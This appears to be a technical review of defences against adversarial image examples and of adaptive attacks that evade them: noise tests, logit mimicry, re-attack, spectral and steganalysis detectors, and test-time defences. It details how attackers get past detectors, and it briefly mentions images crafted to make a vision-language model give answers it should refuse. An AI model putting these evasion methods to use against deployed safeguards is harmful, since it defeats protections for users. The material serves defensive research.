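On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected 99.1 per cent of PGD examples and flagged 0.2 per cent of unaltered images. The next table gives results for a smaller seven-layer network. The last column shows accuracy on attacked images after another classifier, trained on PGD examples, used the standardised gains to correct the labels.

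| Attack | False alarms | Attacked images detected | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 0.8% | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 1.0% | 96.1% | 92.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner, $L_2$ | 4.8% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| PGD computed on noisy copies | 2.8% | 75.5% | 56.6% |

The near-tie doesn't explain these results, because the PGD examples were on average farther from the nearest decision boundary than natural images were, at an $L_2$ distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. The distance from a PGD example to its original was typically 7.5 per cent of the distance to the nearest other image in the data, which is one reason to expect noise to favour the original class.

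That reason holds for any wrong class the attacker picks at random, so the test doesn't depend on the class pattern. It can also recover the original class without a confusion table, which makes it attractive against a random untargeted attack.

In the table's last row, the attacker knows about the noise. Roth and colleagues averaged the attack's loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier would still give the wrong label after noise was added. Detection on the Wide ResNet fell to 71.4 per cent, with 4.5 per cent false alarms, and accuracy after correction fell to 56.0 per cent. This was the wrong attack for testing whether the defence stayed effective against an informed attacker, though Roth and colleagues took the results as evidence that it did.

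### Copying the scores of an ordinary image

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* splits the test's statistic into two parts. Before standardisation, the average gain of class $z$ is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z(x+\eta)_z - Z(x+\eta)_r\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{Z(x)_r - Z(x)_z}_{s_2}$$

The first part, $s_1$, is high when noise lets the other class catch up with or overtake the wrong label. The second part, $s_2$, is the wrong label's lead without noise. In the dog example, $s_1$ is −3 and $s_2$ is 9, which add up to the gain of 6.

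Different attacks fail the test for different reasons. A Carlini–Wagner example with no margin has a small $s_2$, but it is so close to the boundary that noise easily changes its label, which makes $s_1$ too high. A PGD example has an unusually large $s_2$ because the attack keeps increasing the wrong label's lead. Averaging PGD over noisy copies lowers $s_1$, but the wrong label's lead is still too large.

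To pass, the attacker needs an example with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. A simple way is to pick an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and copy its logits:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert Z(x') - Z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

In the dog example, the attacker might copy the logits of a real ship photograph, such as 11 for ship and 3 for dog. This attack always fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier within an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The test caught 17 per cent of the examples with one kind of noise and 10 per cent with ten kinds. When the attacker also averaged the copying objective over noise, the test caught none.

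Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found nearly the same method, which they call the logit mimicry attack. For each class, they average the logits of ordinary images that the classifier assigns to it, once without noise and once with noise. The attacker chooses a class and changes the image until its logits with and without noise match the two averages for that class.

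They tried this on another CIFAR-10 network with the same budget. The table shows how many attacked images the noise test detected when it flagged 5 per cent of ordinary images. Every attack targeted a chosen class. The attacks in the first two columns used the Carlini–Wagner loss with $\kappa = 50$, optimised by PGD.

| Noise level, for pixels from −1 to 1 | Carlini–Wagner loss | Same loss, on noisy copies | Logit mimicry |
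|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

A large margin easily defeats the score-gap detector, but the first column shows that it doesn't defeat the noise test. The last row helps explain why. At a noise level of 10, about 92 per cent of pixel values become fully dark or fully bright. Almost nothing of the picture remains, so the noise can't be moving the image back towards its original class. At that level, the test probably detects the excessive lead, $s_2$, which collapses once the picture is gone.

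In every row, the detection rate against mimicry is below the false-alarm rate, because these adversarial examples resemble a typical member of the wrong class more closely than many real members do. An alarm would therefore make it less likely that the image was a mimicry example.

Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the defence. They trained a small neural network to detect adversarial examples from the logits with and without noise. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught at least 99.0 per cent of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner examples but at most 1.6 per cent of the mimicry ones. Training it on mimicry examples raised detection of these to 62.7 per cent, but when the attacker also optimised against the retrained detector, detection fell to 1.7 per cent. They repeated this cycle of attack and retraining 25 times. The final detector caught 83.1 per cent of the original mimicry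 examples but only 2.9 per cent of those made against it.

Both mimicry attacks let the attacker choose which wrong class the classifier predicts. The attacker can therefore draw a class $r$ at random, which removes the clue in the label, and copy the scores of an ordinary image of class $r$, which removes the clue in the scores. This may require a larger perturbation. The budget of 8/255 allows an $L_2$ perturbation roughly ten times the average for Kwon and colleagues' random untargeted attack, if their distortions are on the 0–255 scale. But neither experiment measured the smallest perturbation that would pass the test, so the perturbation needed could be much smaller than the budget allows.

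The bypasses used normally trained classifiers. Adversarial training makes it hard to match an image of one class to the logits of another with a small perturbation, so copying scores would probably work less well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* leaves open how effective the noise test would be on an adversarially trained classifier, and whether an attacker could beat the two defenses together by directly limiting the wrong label's lead.

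## Can a defender recover the original class by attacking the example again?

In a re-attack, the defender pushes a suspected adversarial example away from its current class until the label changes, then guesses that the new label is the original class. This requires no confusion table or training. It usually works when the attacker kept the perturbation as small as possible, even if the attacker chose the wrong class in advance. It works less often as that chosen class becomes less likely for the original image, and an attacker who knows about the re-attack can probably make it fail.

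### Why the label tends to change back

A re-attack is an ordinary untargeted attack that starts from the adversarial example $x'$ instead of the original image.

Suppose the attacker found the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that causes a misclassification. Every smaller perturbation then leaves the image in its original class $y$, so the defender can recover $y$ by undoing only a tiny fraction of $\delta$.

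This argument is weaker for a random untargeted attack, where $\delta$ is the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier output the randomly drawn class $r$. Shrinking $\delta$ only guarantees that the classifier no longer outputs $r$. It may output $y$ again or a third class.

The defender doesn't know $\delta$, so they have to get the direction from the gradient. Morimoto and colleagues show that this works under three assumptions: the example is close to the boundary of its original class, every class except $y$ and $r$ has a low score, and the network is roughly linear nearby. The re-attack raises the loss for the current label $r$. As with FGSM and PGD, the gradient weights the direction towards every other class by that class's probability. If $y$ is the only other class with much probability, its direction dominates and the re-attack moves towards the boundary with $y$.

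For the 7 that an attacker turned into a 2, the final logits are 7.21 for class 2, 7.20 for class 7 and 6.9 for class 9. Class 7 gets about 57 per cent of the weight in the gradient, and class 9 gets most of the rest. The re-attack should still recover the 7, because its logit is only 0.01 below that of class 2. If the logits for 7 and 9 were swapped, the re-attack would probably return a 9.

### Detecting an example by how little effort it takes

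Researchers first used re-attack for detection. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, proved that a second Carlini–Wagner attack can detect the first. Their proof has three steps:

1. A successful attack with no confidence margin, run for long enough, converges to a point on the decision boundary.
2. If the attacker stops within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of that point, the second attack stays within $3\varepsilon$ of it.
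3. The second perturbation therefore shrinks to zero as the first attack runs longer, while an unaltered image still needs a perturbation of ordinary size.

In the limit, the size of the second perturbation perfectly separates attacked images from unaltered ones. The proof also covers targeted attacks, so an attacker who picks the wrong class at random doesn't avoid this kind of detection. But if there are more than two classes, the proof doesn't guarantee that the second attack returns the image to its original class.

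In experiments that counted the first attack as successful if it produced any wrong label, a second attack returned 4,997 of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 486 of 500 ImageNet images to their original class. With the best threshold on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 96 per cent of attacked images and flagged 4 per cent of unaltered ones.

A defender can also measure effort by counting the iterations of the second attack. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) first estimated each image's distance from the nearest boundary. On CIFAR-10 this averaged 0.385 for unaltered images and 0.0005 for Carlini–Wagner examples. The estimate took about 19 minutes per image, so they counted iterations instead. Their simplest detector flags an image if its count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average for unaltered images, which falsely flags about 10 per cent of unaltered images.

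Attacking the example again recovers the original class less reliably when the first attack didn't minimise the perturbation. FGSM examples on the same CIFAR-10 network were on average 0.274 from the nearest boundary, not much closer than unaltered images.

### Taking the new label as the answer

Morimoto and colleagues measured how often the new label was correct. They used three image datasets, seven attacks and three ways of re-attacking, with 1,000 examples for each combination of dataset and attack. The classifier had labelled every original image correctly, and every attack had succeeded.

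The simplest re-attack is a modified FGSM that computes the gradient once and moves further in that direction until the label changes. The table shows how often this re-attack recovered the original class after an untargeted attack. JSMA changes as few pixels as possible, and LocalSearch is a black-box attack that uses the classifier's output scores to alter a few pixels at a time.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
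|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.9% | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.9% | 100% | 99.1% |
| DeepFool | 97.8% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| JSMA | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| LocalSearch | 93.8% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

Re-attacking with the basic iterative method or DeepFool gave similar results, and no combination of attacks recovered the original class in less than 91 per cent of cases. The defender therefore doesn't need to know which attack was used. The method also recovered at least 97.9 per cent of spoken commands in a test on a speech-recognition network.

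For Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, a DeepFool re-attack changed the label with a perturbation about one five-hundredth the size of the attacker's. This second perturbation almost exactly reversed the attacker's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.978 to the reverse direction, where 1 would be an exact match.

However, the second attack doesn't have to retrace the first to recover the original class. For LocalSearch on CIFAR-10, the similarity was only 0.001, yet re-attack recovered the original class for 91 per cent of the examples. The second attack barely changed the pixels that the first had heavily altered, and a small change in another direction was enough.

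A comparison with random noise suggests why. Morimoto and colleagues made 25 noisy copies of each example and took the most common label. Near a flat boundary, noise should restore the original class about half the time, but at the best noise level it did so for 82 per cent of Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10. They infer that the wrong-class region often bulges into the original class's region, so many directions lead back to the original class.

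A defender can also recover the original class by training a second network, a step that re-attack avoids. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genomes*, trained such a network on features from every layer of the classifier. It predicts both whether an image is adversarial and what its original class was, and they report accuracy above 90 per cent in various attack scenarios.

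### When the attacker chooses the class

The results most relevant to a random untargeted attack come from a second experiment, in which Morimoto and colleagues aimed each attack at the class that the network had ranked second, third, fourth or fifth for the original image. These are the recovery rates on CIFAR-10 with an FGSM re-attack:

| Attack | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
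| Carlini–Wagner | 99.7% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 93.9% | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| JSMA | 99.3% | 89.6% | 82.6% | 76.7% |
| FGSM | 95.7% | 27.0% | 15.2% | 12.2% |

The table leaves out the basic iterative method because one of that method's CIFAR-10 rows is identical to a Carlini–Wagner row and may be a copying error.

Re-attacking recovered the original class for 94.8 per cent of Carlini–Wagner examples aimed at the fifth-ranked class on MNIST, and 83.3 per cent on ImageNet. It uses the example's position relative to the decision boundaries as well as the wrong label, whereas Li and colleagues' decoder used only the label.

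The experiment stopped at the fifth rank, but a wrong class drawn at random on CIFAR-10 ranks lower than that five times in nine. If recovery of Carlini–Wagner examples stayed at 87.7 per cent below the fifth rank, the average for a random class would be about 90 per cent. If it kept falling by about 3.4 points per rank, as it did from third to fifth, the average would be about 85 per cent. Even if re-attack never worked below the fifth rank, it would recover 41 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for a blind guess. No such estimate is possible for ImageNet, because 995 of the 999 wrong classes rank below fifth.

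FGSM examples are much harder to recover because they end up so far from the original. Under the same assumption that the lower ranks are no easier than the fifth, re-attack would recover at most about 23 per cent of randomly targeted ones. But a person or a simple detector would notice perturbations this large on most images. The average perturbation for the fifth-ranked class comes to about 42 grey levels per pixel value, more than five times the largest possible under the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

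Morimoto and colleagues identify two ways recovery can fail. In one, a third class lies between the wrong class and the original, and the re-attack stops there. If an attacker has pushed a dog through the cat region into the ship region, the defender may get "cat". In the other, the wrong and original classes share a boundary, but the gradient points towards a different class. They illustrate both with two-dimensional maps of the network's features, which distort distances and so don't show how common each failure is.

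### The cost of a false alarm

Re-attacking an image always changes its label, so a defender should do it only to images that a detector has flagged. If the detector flags an unaltered image that the classifier had labelled correctly, the re-attack makes the label wrong.

When Morimoto and colleagues combined their method with Zhao and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, one version correctly labelled 88.7 per cent of attacked images and 86.6 per cent of unaltered ones. If ten images in a thousand are adversarial, it correctly labels about nine of them but mislabels about 133 of the other 990. A stricter threshold would mislabel fewer unaltered images but miss more attacks. Even for road signs, this version would make sense only if attacks were common.

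### Perturbing every input

Some defences avoid the need for a detector by adding a corrective perturbation to every image before classifying it. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation on each input, including three that try to counteract the attack directly:

- Hedge Defense changes the image to increase the loss summed over all classes. Its designers expected a wrong label to give way easily and a correct one to hold.
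- Reversal with natural supervision changes the image until differently transformed copies of it look alike to a second network.
- The anti-adversary method changes the image to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already given.

The table compares robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The underlying classifiers had already been through adversarial training.

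| Defence | Originally reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Natural supervision | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |

The first two slightly weakened the classifier. The anti-adversary method made no difference against an attack that uses only labels, because it reinforces the current label and so can't recover the original class. It had seemed effective because it makes the classifier highly confident almost everywhere, which leaves gradients and scores less useful to an attacker.

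The original papers overestimated robust accuracy for all nine defences. Four defences weakened the classifier, and the rest gave at most small improvements while requiring much more computation. Many of the original tests used examples made against the classifier alone. Some used AutoAttack, which by default returns the original image when it fails, so much of the supposedly attacked data was unaltered.

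Research has since moved to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to text descriptions. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, push an image's internal representation away from its current position, using two gradient steps and a budget of 4/255. To limit damage to unaltered images, they first add random noise and measure how far the representation moves:

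$$\tau = \frac{\lVert f(x+n) - f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

Here $f$ is CLIP's image encoder and $n$ is the noise. The defense skips the counterattack if $\tau$ is at least 0.2, meaning the image's embedding moves a lot, because in the paper's tests the embeddings of PGD examples moved less under small noise than those of unaltered images. This is the opposite of the fragility that Hedge Defense and most re-attack detectors rely on, probably because PGD doesn't stop at the decision boundary.

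Across 16 datasets, the method classified attacked images more accurately than other test-time defences. Later versions include *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) and *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which determines for each image whether to intervene and how strongly. *ReACT-CLIP* reports gains of up to 46.5 percentage points over the strongest earlier method. Those gains warrant the same caution as the results that Croce and colleagues re-tested, since *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) acknowledges that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed against them.

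### What a larger confidence margin does

An attacker can make re-attack harder by raising the confidence margin $\kappa$, which moves the example further past the boundary. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 6 increased the number of re-attack iterations from 1.4 to 24.5 and the average perturbation from 0.41 to 0.82. On MNIST, a margin of 8 increased the iterations from 1 to 43 and the perturbation by 48 per cent.

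Their detector still caught every MNIST example up to a margin of 15 and about 97 per cent at 20. An autoencoder like MagNet's caught the rest because they were more distorted. But the attacker did not try to fool the autoencoder, which Carlini and Wagner had already shown how to do. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues combined the detector with adversarial training, and at most 3 per cent of attacks succeeded within an $L_2$ budget of 1.6. Adversarial training accounted for much of this result, since it alone stopped every attack with a margin of 15 or more.

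They also considered an attacker who optimises the iteration count directly, but judged this infeasible because the count has no gradient. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) gives that view some theoretical support. It describes a checker that attacks each input before accepting it, and proves that evading the checker beyond its intended radius is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. To evade an exact checker, the attacker must find an example on which every possible second attack fails. But this is a worst-case result, and practical detectors use approximate attacks that may be easier to fool.

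An attacker can also replace the step count with a substitute that has a gradient. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) did this when testing their own detector in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, by optimising the example so that a single gradient step would change its label. Their detector combines a noise test with a step count, but it flags images that need too many steps rather than too few. On ImageNet, examples that an attacker had pushed deep enough to survive noise took more steps to reach another class than unaltered images did. A defender can therefore detect a margin that is too small by its low count and one that is too large by its high count, but an attacker can still aim for a margin in between.

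In the worst case, Yu and colleagues' detector caught 49 per cent of attacks while flagging 20 per cent of unaltered images. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* later bypassed it as well.

Defences that perturb every input are also limited by their fixed perturbation budget. If an adversarial example is too far inside the wrong class's region for the defender's perturbation to move it out, the label won't change. An attacker can exploit this by making high-confidence examples against the classifier alone, without attacking the defence.

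The effect of the confidence margin on recovery is less clear. Rottmann and colleagues left the margin to future work, and Morimoto and colleagues didn't vary it or test an attacker who knew about the re-attack. Distance from the boundary may not be enough to prevent recovery. On CIFAR-10, LocalSearch examples needed a re-attack about thirteen times as large as Carlini–Wagner examples did, but the method still recovered 91 per cent of the LocalSearch examples.

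An attacker who knows the defence has a more direct option, which is to control the runner-up. After drawing the wrong class $r$, the attacker draws a decoy class $s$ and optimises the example until

$$Z(x')_r > Z(x')_s > Z(x')_y$$

with a clear gap between $s$ and $y$. The re-attack should then tend to return $s$. This needs a larger perturbation, and none of these studies measured how much larger. Copying the logits of an ordinary image of class $r$, as in the attacks on the noise test, would have a similar effect. The runner-up would then be whichever class that ordinary image most resembled, regardless of what the attacked image originally showed.

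## Does the added noise carry a recognisable pattern of its own?

An attacker who picks the wrong class at random still has to compute a perturbation, and the computation leaves traces in the image. Detectors find these traces easily when the attack changes every pixel by the full budget, as FGSM does, but have more trouble when it keeps the perturbation as small as possible, as Kwon and colleagues' random untargeted attack does. A perturbation can also contain faint features of the wrong class. Picking the class at random doesn't remove these features, but they mostly confirm the label the defender already has.

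### The trace of the sign step

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a pixel in an empty patch of sky, where the gradient is tiny, changes as much as one on the edge of a wing. Neighbouring pixels often change in opposite directions, which makes the perturbation look like fine static. Drawing the wrong class $r$ at random changes which pixels become brighter and which become darker, but with FGSM nearly all of them still change by the full $\varepsilon$, so the static should remain.

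A Fourier transform makes the added noise easier to find. It describes an image as a sum of waves, from low frequencies (gradual changes in brightness across the whole picture) to high frequencies (changes from one pixel to the next). Ordinary photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so fine-grained noise stands out.

Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, trained simple linear classifiers on the strengths of these waves to detect attacked images, with a separate detector for each attack. They used about 8,000 CIFAR-10 images and an attacked version of each. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked image higher than a random ordinary one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03, the AUC was 99.7 per cent for FGSM and 97.9 per cent for PGD. Detectors trained on one sign-step attack also worked on the others.

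The same method barely worked on attacks that minimise the perturbation, with an AUC of 60.9 per cent for DeepFool and 56.1 per cent for Carlini–Wagner. The Carlini–Wagner result is the most relevant here because the random untargeted attack is a Carlini–Wagner attack with a random target. Its perturbations are about 50 per cent larger than those of the ordinary version, which should make it slightly easier to detect. Harder and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, so we can't tell from their results how much easier.

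They call the trace mid-frequency because they could detect the attacks using only the middle of their frequency range, but not using only either end. This may be an artefact of how the frequencies are numbered. For an image 32 pixels wide, the standard transform lists the highest frequency in the middle, at position 16, and the second half of the list mirrors the first. If they took their bands straight from that list, the middle bands hold high frequencies and both ends hold low ones, which would explain why the two ends did about equally badly.

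A second version of the detector applies the transform to the outputs of several layers of the network and uses the phase of each wave, meaning its position, instead of its strength. This raised the AUC for Carlini–Wagner to 93.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 84.0 per cent on the similar CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. However, this version depends on one particular network, unlike a detector that uses only the image. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, point out that replacing the classifier changes its internal features, so an existing detector may no longer work. They propose a way to adapt the old detector to the new network.

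### Differences between neighbouring pixels

Steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages in files, offers another method that uses only the image. Hiding a message in a photograph disturbs the usual relationship between neighbouring pixels, and so does an attack. Suppose four neighbouring pixels in a patch of sky have grey levels of 120, 121, 121 and 122. Subtracting each level from the one before it gives −1, 0 and −1. If an attack adds 4, −4, 4 and −4 to the pixels, the differences become 7, −8 and 7, which are very unusual for sky.

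*Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses two existing sets of such measurements. The smaller set has 686, which record how often one small difference between neighbouring pixels follows another. The larger has 34,671, computed after predicting each pixel from its neighbours and subtracting that prediction from the pixel, which removes most of the picture and leaves the noise.

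They then gave more weight to the pixels that an attack was likely to change. To map these pixels, they averaged the results of attacks aimed at 100 randomly chosen classes, because a defender can't know which class the attacker will choose. For Carlini–Wagner examples, the map raised the detection rate of the smaller set from 67.8 to 83.0 per cent. These examples were untargeted, so the improvement suggests that attacks change many of the same pixels whichever class they aim for. This indirectly supports using the method against attacks aimed at randomly drawn classes.

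The experiment used 40,000 ImageNet images and a detector trained separately for each attack. With the larger set and the map, the detector caught 93.4 per cent of Carlini–Wagner examples and wrongly flagged 7.7 per cent of ordinary images. These results are far better than the spectral detector's on CIFAR-10, but Liu and colleagues say their own method doesn't work very well on CIFAR-10 or MNIST because the images are too small. Kwon and colleagues tested their attack only on those two datasets. They also suggested using the attack for steganography, and on larger images Liu and colleagues' detector might reveal that an image contains a hidden message.

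A much simpler detector needs no training. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, divides the energy of an image's brightness changes by the energy of its pixel values:

$$T(x) = \frac{(Gu)^\top P\,(Gu)}{\sum_{i,j} x_{ij}^2}$$

Here $u$ is the image with an extra border, $G$ computes how quickly brightness changes at each point, and $P$ weights the results. "Mimetic" in the title means that $G$ and $P$ preserve properties of ordinary calculus on a pixel grid, with the same accuracy at the edges as in the middle. Static-like noise raises the numerator much more than the denominator, which barely changes.

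Corbino tried the detector on one photograph of peppers, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255. FGSM changed the classifier's label to "doormat" and raised $T$ to 4.1–5.0 times its original value, depending on the version of $G$. PGD changed the label to "maraca" and raised $T$ to 1.9–2.2 times its original value. These ratios compare the attacked picture with its own original, which a defender doesn't have. A photograph of gravel contains much more fine detail than one of a clear sky, so a doubling may not stand out among photographs in general. Setting a usable threshold requires measuring $T$ on many ordinary images, which Corbino didn't do in this experiment.

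### Combining simple measurements

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines 51 measurements of an image. Nine describe its frequencies, 39 its brightness changes, and two its edges and texture. The last measures how far the image lies from a reference set of ordinary images. It feeds these measurements into three small classifiers, using 3,000 attacked and 3,000 ordinary images for each attack.

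When the training and test attacks matched, the best of the three detectors was at least 99.5 per cent accurate. When they differed, accuracy across all three ranged from 86.2 to 99.6 per cent. Some of these tests used DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. The description of the experiment is inconsistent, because it reserves DAmageNet for testing but also reports results for detectors trained on it.

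The 99.7 per cent result for Carlini–Wagner is surprisingly high next to the spectral detector's near failure. Larger images or a version of the attack that adds more noise could explain part of the difference. The accompanying proof doesn't help much, because a detector needs one boundary that works for all images. The proof shows only that a flat boundary can separate an attacked image from its own original in the space of measurements, which is true of any two different points.

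Yang and colleagues also tested images altered to make a vision-language model give answers it should refuse. Accuracy was 86.8 per cent at a budget of 16/255 and 98.2 per cent with no limit on the perturbation. Because these attacks don't aim for a wrong class, they are better evidence than the other tests that the traces come from the optimisation and would remain if the attacker chose the class at random.

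### Covering part of the image

The next test measures how the classifier reacts to the image when part of it is missing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a small mask across the image and run the classifier at each of $n$ positions. They then average the entropy of the class probabilities:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\Big)$$

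Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ with the mask in position $i$. If the classifier assigns 99 per cent probability to one class and 1 per cent to another, the entropy is 0.08 bits. If the probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent, it is 0.97 bits. The detector flags an image when the average entropy exceeds a threshold, for example 0.1.

On CIFAR-10, with a seven-by-seven-pixel mask, the detector was right about 90 per cent of images in the DeepFool test but only 62.5 per cent in the basic iterative method test. Half the images in each test were ordinary, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Li, Xu and colleagues chose the best threshold for each attack, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack. Judging by the rates, each test used only about 200 images, so the 76 per cent result for PGD could easily be off by six points.

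The method needs an accurate classifier. The results above come from a network with 96 per cent accuracy. With a network of the same design but 80.8 per cent accuracy, detection accuracy for PGD fell from 76 to 62 per cent, because the weaker network often had low confidence on ordinary images too. Li, Xu and colleagues also compare their 76 per cent with the 47 per cent of PGD examples that an adversarially trained network resisted. The comparison is misleading, since random guessing would get half the detection decisions right, and detecting an attack doesn't give the correct label.

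The table shows how these detectors perform against the sign-step attacks (FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD) and the two attacks that minimise the perturbation. The measures differ between rows, so only results within the same row can safely be compared.

| Detector | Measure | Sign-step attacks | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image spectrum, CIFAR-10 | AUC | 97.8–99.7% | 60.9% | 56.1% |
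| Phase inside the network, CIFAR-10 | AUC | 99.6–99.9% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Steganalysis, ImageNet | Attacked images caught | 97.2–99.4% | 95.3% | 93.4% |
| FeatureLens | Accuracy | 99.75–99.85% | not tested | 99.7% |
| Sliding mask, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 62.5–85.5% | 90.0% | not tested |

The sliding mask is better suited to detecting DeepFool, and the image spectrum to detecting the basic iterative method. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so its perturbation is faint, but masking part of the image can easily change the wrong label. The basic iterative method goes further past the boundary, which makes the wrong label more stable but the perturbation easier to detect in the spectrum. A defender could combine the two tests, although an attacker who knew about both could look for a perturbation that passes them.

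None of these experiments reports separate results for randomly drawn classes, so we can only infer how a random choice affects the patterns. The sign-step traces should remain, because the step has the same form for every target. The fragility that the mask detects should also remain if the attacker stops at the decision boundary, because any class can end up only slightly ahead of the others.

### Smooth perturbations

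An attacker can avoid the static by using a perturbation that changes slowly across the image. As a control, Corbino's experiment included one such perturbation, a wave with two cycles in each direction and the same maximum change as the attacks. It left $T$ within 1 per cent of its original value, because it changes neighbouring pixels by almost the same amount. On an image 227 pixels wide, the wave has roughly 2,600 times less energy in its pixel-to-pixel differences than random static of the same maximum size.

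Corbino doesn't report whether the wave fooled the classifier, and there is no reason why it should have. An attacker would have to search for a smooth perturbation that works. Fawzi and colleagues found that attacks confined to a random fraction $f$ of the dimensions need about $1/\sqrt{f}$ times the minimum perturbation, which gives a rough idea of how large a smooth one would be. Keeping only the slowest sixteenth of the waves in a CIFAR-10 image would then make the perturbation about four times as large. For Kwon and colleagues' attack, that means an average $L_2$ distance of about 0.66, if their figures are on the 0–255 scale, which is still well below the 1.74 that the usual $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows.

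However, the slowest waves aren't a random choice of dimensions, and networks respond to them differently. According to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples cause the errors in convolutional networks. In Transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them, the low and middle frequencies are particularly effective. A smooth attack is therefore probably harder than estimated against a convolutional network and easier against a Transformer.

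An attacker can choose the frequencies of the noise without restricting the choice of class. They can draw a class $r$ at random and then look for the smallest smooth perturbation that makes the classifier output $r$. A detector trained on static would find little in such a perturbation, though one trained on smooth perturbations might do better.

### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation $v$ is a single change that fools the classifier on most images:

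$$C(x+v) \neq C(x) \ \text{ for most images } x, \qquad \lVert v\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker computes $v$ once and adds it to every image, so the attack takes very little computation to run. It also tends to produce a few dominant wrong labels, the sinks that Mopuri and colleagues found. In a linear classifier, this happens because the score of class $i$ is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights $w_i$, so adding $v$ changes that score by $w_i \cdot v$, whatever the image shows. The classifier then predicts the class whose score increases most, unless the original class was far ahead.

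If the attacker adds the same noise $v$ to every image, the defender can estimate it by averaging $N$ attacked images and subtracting the average ordinary image. The pictures mostly cancel, leaving $v$ with an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$ per pixel, where $\sigma$ is the pixel's standard deviation across images. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and $v$ changes each pixel by 10/255, or 0.039, a thousand images reduce the error to 0.008, about a fifth of the change. The defender can then subtract the estimate from new images, or add it to clean images and train a network to recover the originals.

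A network can also repair the damage inside the classifier. Li, Xu and colleagues mention a 2020 defence by Borkar and colleagues against universal attacks. It regenerates selected features instead of filtering noise out of them. Both kinds of repair recover the original class without using the wrong label.

The random untargeted attack avoids this because it computes a new perturbation for every image. To save time, an attacker could instead prepare one universal perturbation for each class and pick among them at random. On CIFAR-10 that means ten perturbations, and the defender could tell from the classifier's output which one the attacker had used. The defender could then sort the suspicious images by label and average each group, which would take about ten times as many images as before, or a thousand times as many with a thousand classes. This is an inference from how the attack works,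 and it assumes that each perturbation reliably produces its own class.

### Features of the wrong class

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) shows that the static in a perturbation contains patterns that help to identify the wrong class. The researchers call a feature useful if it correlates with a class on average, and non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. People don't notice such features, but a classifier trained only for accuracy uses any feature that improves it.

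Their central experiment comes very close to a random untargeted attack:

1. Take each training image and draw a class $t$ at random.
2. Perturb the image slightly until a normally trained classifier labels it $t$.
3. Replace the image's correct label with $t$. A picture of a dog might now have the label "ship".
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

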